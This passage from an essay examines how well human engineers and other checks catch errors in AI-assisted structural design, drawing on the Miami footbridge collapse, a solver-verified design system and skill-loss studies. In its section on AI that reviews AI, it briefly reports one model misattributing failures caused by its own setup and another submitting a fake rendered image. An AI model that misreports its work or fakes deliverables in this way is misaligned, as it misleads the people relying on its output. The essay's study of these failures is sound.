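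Since 2% is about 3.3 times 0.6%, the better tool's advantage disappears if its surviving errors are on average more than 3.3 times as harmful. This could happen if the tool stops making simple mistakes with dimensions but still occasionally leaves out an entire load. The public as a whole also loses the advantage if cheaper design leads firms to produce more than 3.3 times as many connections.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose the reviewer of the better tool wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct connections. Catching 40% of the tool's errors removes 0.4 percentage points of error, but the false corrections add almost 0.5, so the share of wrong connections rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The designs would have been slightly safer without the review. Engineers seldom discuss this possibility, perhaps because it is hard to imagine a careful person making a sound design worse. But it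 fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the human.

Finally, an error rate of 0.6% is low for one connection, but the errors add up across a whole structure. A building with 400 such connections would contain 2.4 errors on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.994⁴⁰⁰, or about 91%. Most would be harmless because structures have safety margins. But the two walkways in Kansas City fell because of a single type of joint, so an engineer cannot rely on most errors being harmless.

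### Green's objection

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring oversight can affect which tools people accept. He reviewed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms, for example to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many allow such an algorithm on condition that an official can override it. According to Green, research shows that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, legitimise faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the official overseeing the algorithm.

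Poor review can leave the public less safe than no review if a tool is accepted only because review was promised. Suppose a town would reject a design tool that gets 10% of connections wrong, but accepts it because an engineer will check everything. If the engineer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of connections are still wrong. If the engineer has only an afternoon and catches 30%, 7% are still wrong, and the town would have been safer without the promise of review, because it would have rejected the tool.

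Green would still allow human oversight of algorithms, but he would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both. Laux (2024) is more optimistic in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, for instance by having overseers decide collectively, serve for limited periods and give reasons.

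An engineer can check a calculation more easily than an official can check a prediction of reoffending, so Green's evidence is a poor guide to how well engineers can catch errors in one. The official has nothing to compare the prediction with and may never learn whether it was right, whereas an engineer who doubts a girder can calculate the bending moment within minutes. Engineers also have weeks rather than moments, and can lose their licence over a mistake. These advantages help much less with things that no equation covers, such as a load nobody mentioned or a joint that an inspector cannot reach. They also help only if the engineer does the calculation. The designers of Sleipner A had all of these advantages and still missed an error in their analysis.

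Green's demand for evidence seems right for engineering too, but the profession mostly doesn't meet it. Licensing boards and professional societies require a licensed engineer to review the work, but none of the rules described so far requires anyone to measure what errors the reviewer catches. Samsami similarly criticizes both the European and American rules. In her view, a firm should call its oversight effective only after showing that it is, and should state how much reviewing capacity it has relative to its volume of output.

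### Working practices that improve detection

Samsami's suggestion is easy to put into practice. An engineer who has four hours to review 400 connections can spend 36 seconds on each. At five minutes each, the review would take more than 33 hours. A firm that does this calculation before it accepts the job can add time or decide openly which connections will get a light check. Research that Samsami cites suggests that people check less when checking is laborious, so engineers are most likely to check the complicated connections too little, even though those most need attention.

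Engineers can also estimate the answer before they look at the tool's. For the footbridge, that means working out the crowd's 270 kilonewton-metres on paper before opening the model's girder schedule. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of deliberate friction with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Both groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements least, which may explain why software makers rarely build them in. The evidence is mixed, since the order made little difference to the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study. But an estimate takes only a few minutes, and Sleipner A is a good reason to make one. For the same reason, and given what Tufano and colleagues found,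 reviewers should read the whole drawing set themselves before they see an AI tool's list of suspected errors.

Rejecting an output should not take the reviewer more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy did not reliably help. People who were already sceptical of AI found more errors than those who were enthusiastic about it. An engineering firm could let the reviewer flag a doubtful connection and have someone else redesign it. It might also hesitate to give the review to the colleague who championed the tool.

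A firm can estimate its detection rate by planting errors. Airport security software already does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. An engineering firm could copy a finished drawing set, insert 20 realistic errors, including a few omissions, and give it to a reviewer in the normal course of work. If the reviewer finds 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with only 20 errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. Several such tests a year would narrow that range and show which types of error people miss. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which should keep them more alert. The firm must make sure that nobody builds from the copy.

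Such a test would also show which errors people are poorly suited to catch. If reviewers find nearly every missing load but only a third of mismatched bolt grades, the firm should use software to check bolt grades and have the engineer check loads.

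## What automatic checks and second reviewers can do

A program can compare 400 bolt grades with a specification in seconds, as accurately on the last bolt as on the first, while human reviewers miss a good share of the errors that researchers plant. The fifth premise in the argument for human responsibility, that no other check does as well as a licensed engineer's review, is therefore false if taken literally. It is more plausible for errors in the information that all the other checks rely on, such as a load that somebody got wrong at the start.

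### A solver that returns its objections

The structural design system that Luo and colleagues built is a good test of what software can do, because a language model proposes each design but has no say in whether it passes. That decision belongs to an external verifier, a program separate from the model. The user describes a structure in ordinary words, and the model turns the description into a list of parameters, including the span, the loads, the material and the member sizes. A finite element solver calculates the forces and deflections, and a code checker compares them with limits based on Chinese standards for steel and concrete. In symbols,

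V = Φ(Ψ(θ))

where θ is the list of parameters, Ψ is the solver, Φ is the code checker and V is the resulting list of violations.

If the program finds no violations, the design complies. Otherwise it writes each violation into a new request to the language model, with the actual value, the limit and the kind of change needed. If a beam sags 21% more than the limit allows, for example, the request calls for a deeper section or a stronger material and forbids a smaller section. The solver then tests the revised design, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times. A second stage scores compliant designs on safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. When a score is low, the model proposes three variants, and the program analyses each one and keeps the best.

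Luo and colleagues ran 44 cases ten times each, with and without this feedback:

| Structure | Cases | Runs that complied without feedback | Runs that complied with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Without feedback, a single prompt and a team of five AI agents both produced compliant designs 56.8% of the time. The improvement came from the solver's feedback, which required two to three times as much computing, or about 0.05 yuan per design.

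The failures are encouraging too. About six of the 440 runs with feedback, all of them on frames, ended without a compliant design. The loop can resize members but not rearrange them, so it cannot repair a frame with a bad layout. In these cases the program marked the design as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to the engineer. An engineer can work with a tool that fails this way much more easily than with one that delivers a plausible drawing every time.

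Luo and colleagues conclude that compliance here comes from the verifier, not the quality of the language model, but they have little evidence for this. They replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five cases, and every run complied with either model, so the test could not show a difference in compliance. They also did not try the second model without feedback. Several more capable models have appeared since, and one of them might well design a compliant truss at the first attempt.

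The 98.6% also refers to a narrow kind of compliance. The structures were flat and behaved elastically, and the checks covered criteria such as deflection, stress and the slenderness of truss members in compression. A footbridge also needs sound connections and foundations, and it must not bounce too much. A smaller problem is that the paper classes eight of the twelve simply supported beams as undersized at the start, yet all twelve passed without feedback, so its estimates of each stage's contribution are doubtful.

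Still, an engineer probably gains little by repeating the solver's arithmetic when sizing the members of an ordinary frame. Jeon and colleagues rely on the same division of labour in their system for calculating failure probabilities. If the solver fails, the system has to report the failure instead of interpreting a nonexistent result.

### A correct calculation with the wrong load

A verifier can only test the structure described in θ, and the language model writes θ. Suppose a floor beam spans 8 metres between simple supports, and the neighbouring beams are 4 metres away on each side, so it carries a strip of floor 4 metres wide. The design load, already increased by the safety factors in the code, is 6 kilonewtons per square metre. Each metre of beam therefore carries w = 6 × 4 = 24 kilonewtons, and the bending moment in the middle is

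M = wL²/8 = 24 × 8² / 8 = 192 kilonewton-metres.

The tool first proposes a beam with a moment resistance of 160. The solver finds that the moment is 1.20 times that resistance, so the checker rejects the beam and the model switches to one with a resistance of 210. The ratio of moment to resistance falls to 0.91, and the new beam passes.

Now suppose the model misreads the drawing and enters a width of 2 metres. The load halves, and the solver correctly calculates a moment of 96. The original beam passes at 0.60. Since it looks oversized, the second stage might replace it with a beam that can resist only 110, which also passes, at 96/110 = 0.87. With the real load, the ratio is 192/110 = 1.75. The safety factors do not cover an error this large. If they average about 1.45, the real load without them still produces a moment of about 132, more than the new beam's design strength of 110.

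The loop rescued the design when the load was correct, but with the wrong load it made the design worse, going from a first beam that was 20% overloaded to a final one that is 75% overloaded. The trimming in Luo and colleagues' tests was far less aggressive. The average of the lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, which still leaves a great deal of spare strength. But spare strength also protects against unnoticed errors, so an optimiser that trims it removes some of that protection.

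A second solver, a more accurate solver, or an engineer rechecking the calculation line by line would not help if each started from the same stated load of 12 kilonewtons per metre, because all of them would get 96.

Luo and colleagues anticipated misreadings of this kind. Before the solver starts, their program checks that the model has joints, supports and loads. It then shows the user a preview of the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for approval. In the benchmark, however, a script gave the approval, so the results do not show how often a person would spot a wrong width. The error might be hard to spot, because an arrow marked 12 kilonewtons per metre looks reasonable to anyone who has not worked out that it should say 24. Jeon and colleagues also have the user confirm or correct the main decisions, so their approach likewise relies on the user to notice errors.

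Software can catch the wrong width if it checks it against another source. Suppose five such beams support a floor measuring 8 by 20 metres. The beams together must carry the floor's total design load of 8 × 20 × 6 = 960 kilonewtons, but a calculation using the wrong width gives them only 480. A program that took the floor area from the architect's model and compared the two totals would immediately find that half the load was missing. Somebody has to think of writing that check, but afterwards it runs on every project.

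The check would not catch every error. If the owner plans to store heavy archives on the floor and has mentioned this only in a meeting, both totals will agree on a load that is too low. The engineer who was at the meeting has information that none of the programs has. This is the strongest argument for the fifth premise, and it depends more on the engineer's access to the client and the site than on skill at checking drawings.

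### Independent checks and plan review

In an independent check, a person or firm that did not produce the design reviews it using their own assumptions. For the floor beam, the checker would measure the spacing on the architect's plan before looking at the designer's load table.

Germany has made this a regular part of building control. The *Prüfingenieur*, the state-recognised checking engineer, usually recalculates the important members with a separate model and often inspects the reinforcement on site before the contractor pours the concrete. State rules set the fee according to the value and difficulty of the structure, so checking engineers do not compete on price. Britain requires a separate organisation to check its most complex road bridges, largely because several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970 and 1971. Good figures on how many errors either system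 catches are hard to find.

Public plan review in the United States is usually lighter. A reviewer may well ask why one sheet shows beams 4 metres apart when the calculations use a 2-metre width, but only if they look at both, and they may have dozens of other applications waiting. The main benefit of plan review is that the reviewer works for the public and can refuse a permit, which the designer's colleague cannot do.

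Some authorities have begun to automate part of this work. After the January 2025 wildfires, the city and county of Los Angeles turned to software from Archistar that uses AI to check house plans against zoning and building rules. Owners can run their plans through it before they apply for a permit, and officials still decide whether to grant one. Singapore's CORENET X automatically checks 3D building models against some regulations, mostly with fixed rules instead of a generative model. Singapore's timetable made the system compulsory for large new projects from October 2025 and for other new projects from October 2026.

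Programs like these are well suited to checks such as whether a house stands too close to its boundary or a staircase is too narrow. They would not detect the wrong load on the floor beam unless they also compared the structural calculations with the plans. They could still improve structural review indirectly if officials used the time saved to check the calculations. An authority could instead use that time to clear its backlog, which may be tempting if AI makes permit drawings so cheap that applications increase.

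### A bridge that passed its peer review

On 15 March 2018, a 53-metre concrete span of an unfinished footbridge for Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami and killed six people. The contractor had put the span in place five days earlier. An outside firm, Louis Berger, had certified the design. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* gives the probable cause as calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, and lists Louis Berger's inadequate peer review as a contributing factor.

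Florida's written rules for such a review were good. The state's design manual required independent verification using different programs and processes from the designer's, not just a check of the designer's own plans and calculations. FIGG originally planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the state's transportation department insisted on a separate firm, so FIGG collected bids. According to NTSB, Louis Berger first bid $110,000, and the other two firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. A day later, Louis Berger lowered its fee to $61,000. It also cut the time from ten weeks to seven, while the agreed scope officially stayed the same.

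Louis Berger's engineer built a separate model in different software, but he modelled the bridge as it would stand when complete, with a second span and a tower. He did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints between the members. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money for it. The bridge failed at a joint while the main span was standing alone.

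Engineers at the Federal Highway Administration later calculated the force acting to slide that joint apart. Four people each built a model in a different software package, and their results ranged from about 8,000 to 8,200 kilonewtons. FIGG had designed the joint for a force about 46% lower. It had also overestimated the joint's strength and provided 4.8 square inches of steel across it, roughly 13 square inches less than the joint needed.

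The four models agreed closely, which suggests that the choice of software mattered very little. Any competent analysis of that joint at that stage would probably have revealed the problem. ENR reports that investigators from the federal workplace safety agency similarly believed that Louis Berger could have found the deficiencies if it had checked that stage. FIGG had a model that gave a higher force for the joint, but NTSB could not establish why FIGG did not use the result.

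The state did not make up for the weak review. Florida required the reviewing firm to have a special qualification for complex concrete bridges, and it had turned down Louis Berger's application for that qualification in 2013. Because of a data error, the state's website listed the firm as qualified, and nobody looked further. The state also accepted the nearly complete plans without the review documents that its manual required. When the state asked for the certificates in November 2017, FIGG sent them the same day. The certificates showed that a review had taken place, but not that it had left out the joints.

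Other people had a chance to intervene later. Cracks appeared at the joint on 24 February and grew to more than 40 times the width engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. On the morning of the collapse, the university, the designer, the contractor, the inspection firm and the state all attended a meeting about them. FIGG proposed retightening the steel rods in the diagonal member without an outside review, and nobody closed the road. The bridge fell while workers were tightening the rods. All five organisations knew about the cracks, but in practice they relied on one firm, FIGG, to interpret them, and FIGG had made the original error.

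The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had explicitly required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. Such a specific rule is also useful for AI-assisted design, because a firm can easily meet a general requirement for "independent verification" by giving a second program the same incomplete question.

### When two checks miss the same errors

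Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of the errors in a design, so each misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 30% get through. More generally, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, this is 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is 1.

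Reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are arithmetic slips and half are omitted loads. Two reviewers each catch 95% of the slips but only 45% of the omitted loads, or 70% of all errors. Even if they work separately, they both miss 0.05² of the slips and 0.55² of the omitted loads, or about 15% of all errors. If a reviewer with the opposite strengths replaces one of them, the new reviewer also catches 70% overall, but the share of errors that both miss drops to 0.05 × 0.55, or just under 3%.

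| Two reviewers who each catch 70% | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same errors | 30% |
| They have the same strengths and weaknesses | 15% |
| Their misses are fully independent | 9% |
| They have opposite strengths | 3% |

The figures are invented, but they give a reason to pair an engineer with software instead of with a second engineer who has the same training, at least if the engineer concentrates on errors the software cannot detect. They also show why a firm cannot judge a second check by its detection rate alone, since a mediocre check that finds new errors can be more useful than an excellent one that only repeats the first check's findings.

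In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. The experiment did not cover structural calculations, but engineers who learn from the same textbooks and use the same design codes could easily miss the same errors.

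The most practical way for a design firm to reduce the overlap is to control what the second reviewer receives. A checker who works out the loads from the architect's plans, the soil report and the owner's brief before seeing the designer's loads can find a 2-metre width that should be 4 metres, which a checker given the finished calculation package would probably miss. Working out the loads independently takes longer, so the fee matters. Louis Berger's engineer apparently knew that the joints needed attention, so the gap in Miami came more from the terms of the job than from a lack of understanding.

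### AI that reviews AI

When one AI model checks another's work, the check is independent only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Some firms will be tempted to count it as an independent check because it is cheap.

Different AI models seem to make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on existing tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was especially large among the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models in that study are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from reviewing drawings. But if the pattern has held, using a different company's leading model as the reviewer will make the review less independent than the brand names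 suggest.

A model is an even weaker reviewer of its own work, because it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the error, as designers do when they check their own calculations. The leading models still make errors that somebody has to find. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on tests at the research group Epoch AI, where six recent models attempted tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

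In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra made an error that it was badly placed to notice. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the model ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models, when its own setup had caused them. As with the wrong width on the floor beam, the calculation was fine, but the premise was wrong and the later steps built on it.

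A test of paid freelance work, including architecture and computer-aided design, gave similar results. The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the results, reports that the Center also tried using AI judges. They ranked the models in roughly the right order but rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendered image, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

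AI reviewers were also useful in the same project. In the latest round, agents worked in pairs, with one doing the job and the other acting as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and returned the work with a list of faults until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center credits this arrangement with turning extra spending into better results. An AI reviewer can therefore improve a design by finding some of its faults, but its approval is poor evidence that none remain. An engineering firm could reasonably run such a reviewer on every drawing before a person sees it, as long as the firm does not shorten the person's review just because the AI found nothing.

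Giving the AI reviewer tools to test the design should help more than giving it a different personality. A model that can open the structural file, run the solver and compare the total load with the floor area has evidence that the first model did not produce, so its errors depend less on what the two models have in common. The engineer of record is still responsible for any errors the reviewer misses.

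### Relaxing review in stages

If a tool proves reliable, a firm will want to review less of its output. The firm could reduce review in stages, starting with a narrow task such as standard bolted connections. An engineer might approve each of the first 100 connections before it goes into the drawings, review the next 400 after the drawings are finished, and then check only a sample.

Reviewing finished drawings is less risky than it sounds, because weeks or months normally pass before anyone fabricates a connection, and the firm only has to complete the review in that time.

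The thresholds need more thought, because an engineer who checks 100 connections and finds no errors could plausibly be using a tool with an error rate as high as 3%. Such a tool would produce 100 correct connections in a row about one time in twenty. After 500 connections with no errors found, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the engineer notices every error. If the engineer catches only 70% of them, the 0.6% rises to about 0.9%, and a building with 400 connections could contain three or four bad ones.

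Sampling also protects a single building much less than it may appear to. If 4 of the 400 connections are wrong and the engineer checks 20 at random, the sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one bad connection. Over fifty such buildings, the same sampling would almost certainly reveal a problem with the tool, so it is a sensible way to monitor the tool but a poor way to protect the people in any particular building. The firm would still need a solver to check all 400 connections, and an engineer to look at every one whose failure could bring down a floor or a bridge deck.

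Engineers also get little warning from structures in use. A weak connection may hold for decades until a crowd or storm overloads it, so a firm that waits for complaints will learn almost nothing about its error rate. Its only early feedback comes from the reviews it is proposing to reduce. This is a reason to keep reviewing a sample of designs permanently and to occasionally plant known errors in it.

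It probably makes sense to relax review one task at a time, as Epoch did. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But the same model failed to design a more complex graphic. A firm might similarly stop checking every standard bolted connection while still reviewing every load calculation.

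The record of past performance applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. Vendors replace their models so often that a small firm might never reach 500 connections before the next update. Starting again from the first stage each time would be expensive, and ignoring the update would defeat the purpose of the stages. As a compromise, the firm can keep a fixed set of past connections with known answers, including the ones that earlier versions got wrong, and run each new version on the whole set before deciding which stage it should start from.

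## Keeping engineers competent to check AI work

Engineers can test each new version of a design tool on connections with known answers only if someone can work out those answers. The sixth premise in the argument for human responsibility is that people with this ability will remain available. That premise could be false if experienced engineers lose skill by relying on AI, or if junior engineers never gain it because AI can now do much of the work they used to learn from.

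### Competence and the highway CD-ROM

Licensing bodies mostly judge competence by a person's background. NSPE's code of ethics lets engineers take on an assignment only when "qualified by education or experience in the specific technical fields involved". A licence alone does not meet this condition, because in most American states a single PE licence covers every branch of engineering. A chemical engineer may hold the same licence as a bridge designer and has to recognise the limits of their own competence.

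In NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design* (Case 98-3), a chemical engineer with no experience of designing or building facilities ordered a disc of standard designs and began to offer both services. The disc was advertised by post as letting any engineer specify, design and price a construction project by pointing and clicking. The advertisement read, "Never designed a highway before? No problem." The Board of Ethical Review found the engineer's conduct unethical. It compared the purchase to a certificate from a diploma mill, because the engineer had in effect certified their own competence.

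The Board drew on this opinion in Case 24-2, although the engineer there had the right background and lacked only a mentor and experience with the tool. Engineers may not use AI to do work they would be unqualified to do without it. A structural engineer may use AI to speed up the design of a footbridge truss, but a chemical engineer with no structural training may not seal the same design, even if it is perfect, because that engineer could not tell a good design from a bad one.

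The rule still has to leave room for learning, since every engineer has to design a type of structure for the first time. Clayton gives students the example of a structural engineer who asks AI what to check in a type of structure they have never designed. AI has helped with education if the engineer then studies the code provisions and works through examples. But an engineer who only works down the AI's list will have no way to notice an item it left out. The Board's older opinions suggest that it is safer to bring in someone who already has the background.

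### Whether a reviewer must be able to design

An engineer overseeing an AI tool may need to be able to design a footbridge without it, judge a finished design, and recognise when a job is outside the range where the tool works.

A good designer may still not know a tool's limits. NSPE recalls that the Board raised this in Case 90-6, when it wanted engineers to be trained in computer-aided design, "including the limitations of current technology". Engineers don't learn those limitations from years of designing bridges, and that knowledge can go out of date with each release of the tool.

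It is unclear whether someone can judge a design without being able to produce one. The best argument that they cannot is that omissions are hard to see in a finished drawing, and an engineer who has designed footbridges from scratch knows what to look for. Designing also teaches engineers roughly how large components should be, so they can spot a badly undersized girder before doing any calculations.

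People competently judge many things they cannot make. Inspectors, for example, judge welds without being welders. Junior engineers might even learn faster by reviewing, because they could see the problems in fifty AI designs in the year it takes them to detail one bridge, provided that someone shows them which errors they missed.

The weld inspector, however, has test equipment and written limits for each kind of flaw. People seem able to judge work they don't do themselves when a standard lists nearly everything that matters, but no standard lists every load on a bridge in a particular park. A reviewer therefore probably needs practice in setting up designs, which means finding the loads, deciding how the structure will carry them and estimating the main sizes. Practice in drawing every bolt seems less important.

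### What junior engineers used to learn from routine work

American boards generally expect the four or so years of experience before a PE licence to be progressive, meaning that the work gets harder and the responsibility grows, and they rely on supervisors to vouch for it. In the early years a graduate might calculate beams, draft connection details and check bolt schedules. A senior engineer marks the mistakes in red, and the graduate gradually learns which ones matter.

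Clients paid for this routine work, so firms got much of their training almost as a by-product. If a tool drafts the details in minutes, the firm has to pay for the same training separately. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees worried about this loss of routine practice. A graduate could also meet a four-year experience requirement by passing requests to a drafting tool, without ever having set up a design.

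Each firm also has a reason to leave training to other firms. A firm that hires fewer graduates saves money now and can recruit experienced engineers later, but this stops working if most firms do it.

The damage would appear slowly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that engineers practise for 35 years after they qualify, and that those who trained before AI catch 80% of errors in a review while those who trained with it catch 50%. After ten years, the AI-trained group would make up about 29% of reviewers, and the average detection rate would have fallen only to 71%. A firm that never measures its detection rate could easily miss a decline of that size.

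### Skill loss among experienced doctors

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by 6 percentage points (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

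A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

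| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' later results without AI were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything lasting. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest effect.

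The Polish result has other possible explanations. The patients differed somewhat before and after, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. They still found as many advanced adenomas as before.

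Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any lost skill may return once doctors stop using AI. This offers limited reassurance to an engineering firm, because it would keep using AI for most projects and work by hand only occasionally.

Colonoscopy is also very different from structural design. The doctor has to notice a shape in a moving image, while an engineer can go back to a drawing and calculate. The closest engineering task is probably scanning 60 drawing sheets for anything that looks odd. The studies provide less evidence about whether engineers would forget how to calculate a load.

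### Learning with AI

The evidence on beginners is more worrying, though mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. It reports that students given unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their results in mathematics practice by 48% but then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". When they later worked alone, those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily.

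Professionals can learn less when they use AI for unfamiliar work. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI, and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the AI's work tended to learn more than those who delegated the task to the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill, because the tests came soon after the work.

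AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though that difference is statistically weaker. Students who used AI for explanations kept most of their advantage, while the few who had it write the essay lost theirs. The students chose how to use AI, so these last two groups may have differed in other ways.

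Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. If engineers are similar, experienced designers will learn more from using AI than junior ones will.

*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to engineering training. In it, 95 undergraduates with no background in construction studied the same introductory slides. Some then reviewed the slides again, some questioned a course chatbot freely, and some gave the chatbot a fixed series of five requests, including one for a real-world example and one for the most important misconception. On questions that required an explanation, the slide group averaged 9.7 out of 18, the free-use group 10.5 and the guided group 12.4.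 Only guided use was clearly better than reviewing the slides. The students were tested immediately afterward, so the results do not show that the guided group would spot a missing load on a drawing a year later.

Other studies of engineering students reveal more about habits and opinions than about skill. In Shakiba and Chaffey's study, software engineering students rated as perfect 82.2% of the AI outputs they recorded, but nobody checked whether those ratings were correct. In Clayton's structural engineering class, all eight groups wrote that a competent engineer must check AI's work. Clayton concluded that students who are used to treating AI as the expert have to become the expert who checks it. That describes the task well, but it isn't evidence that the students can do it.

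### Remedies and what they cost

Guided use has the best evidence. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including the one by Hou and colleagues, that randomly assigned some learners to be guided towards explanations, hints or their own notes. Later test scores improved in four of the six. A firm could set up its tools so that junior engineers must enter an estimate before seeing a girder size, though it would lose some of the speed it bought the tools for.

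None of these trials tested the other obvious remedies on practising engineers, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. The simplest is to have juniors do some work without AI. If they spent a tenth of an 1,800-hour year this way, the 180 hours would cost the firm $9,000 per junior at $50 an hour. Juniors should use that time to work out loads, structural layouts and rough sizes, and leave the bolt schedules to software. North Carolina already requires engineers to be able to reproduce AI output without AI, which gives firms there a reason to maintain this practice.

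Supervised review takes less time. The junior and a senior engineer each review the same AI design, write down what they found and then compare notes. If the senior engineer would have reviewed the design anyway, a two-hour discussion each month adds 24 hours a year. The project also gets a second reviewer. However, a senior engineer must have those two hours to spare, and the firms that most need this arrangement may be those that have made the deepest staff cuts.

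Firms that plant errors in drawings to test their reviewers can also use those drawings for training, as long as they tell the reviewers afterwards which errors they missed. A senior engineer might need a day to prepare a realistic set, but a whole office can use it. The errors should include omissions, because a junior engineer who only looks for wrong numbers may learn to trust any drawing whose numbers are right.

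Licensing exams already require candidates to work without AI, in a test centre with the permitted references on screen. But most questions have a single correct answer, and *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) warns against treating a pass in the FE exam, the first of the two licensing exams, as a measure of general engineering capability. Examiners could instead give candidates a flawed design with its site data and ask what is wrong or missing. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers has long set an exam in which candidates propose two different schemes for a structure and develop one of them, which tests many of the skills a reviewer needs. Such exams take longer to write and mark, and examiners may disagree about what makes a good answer.

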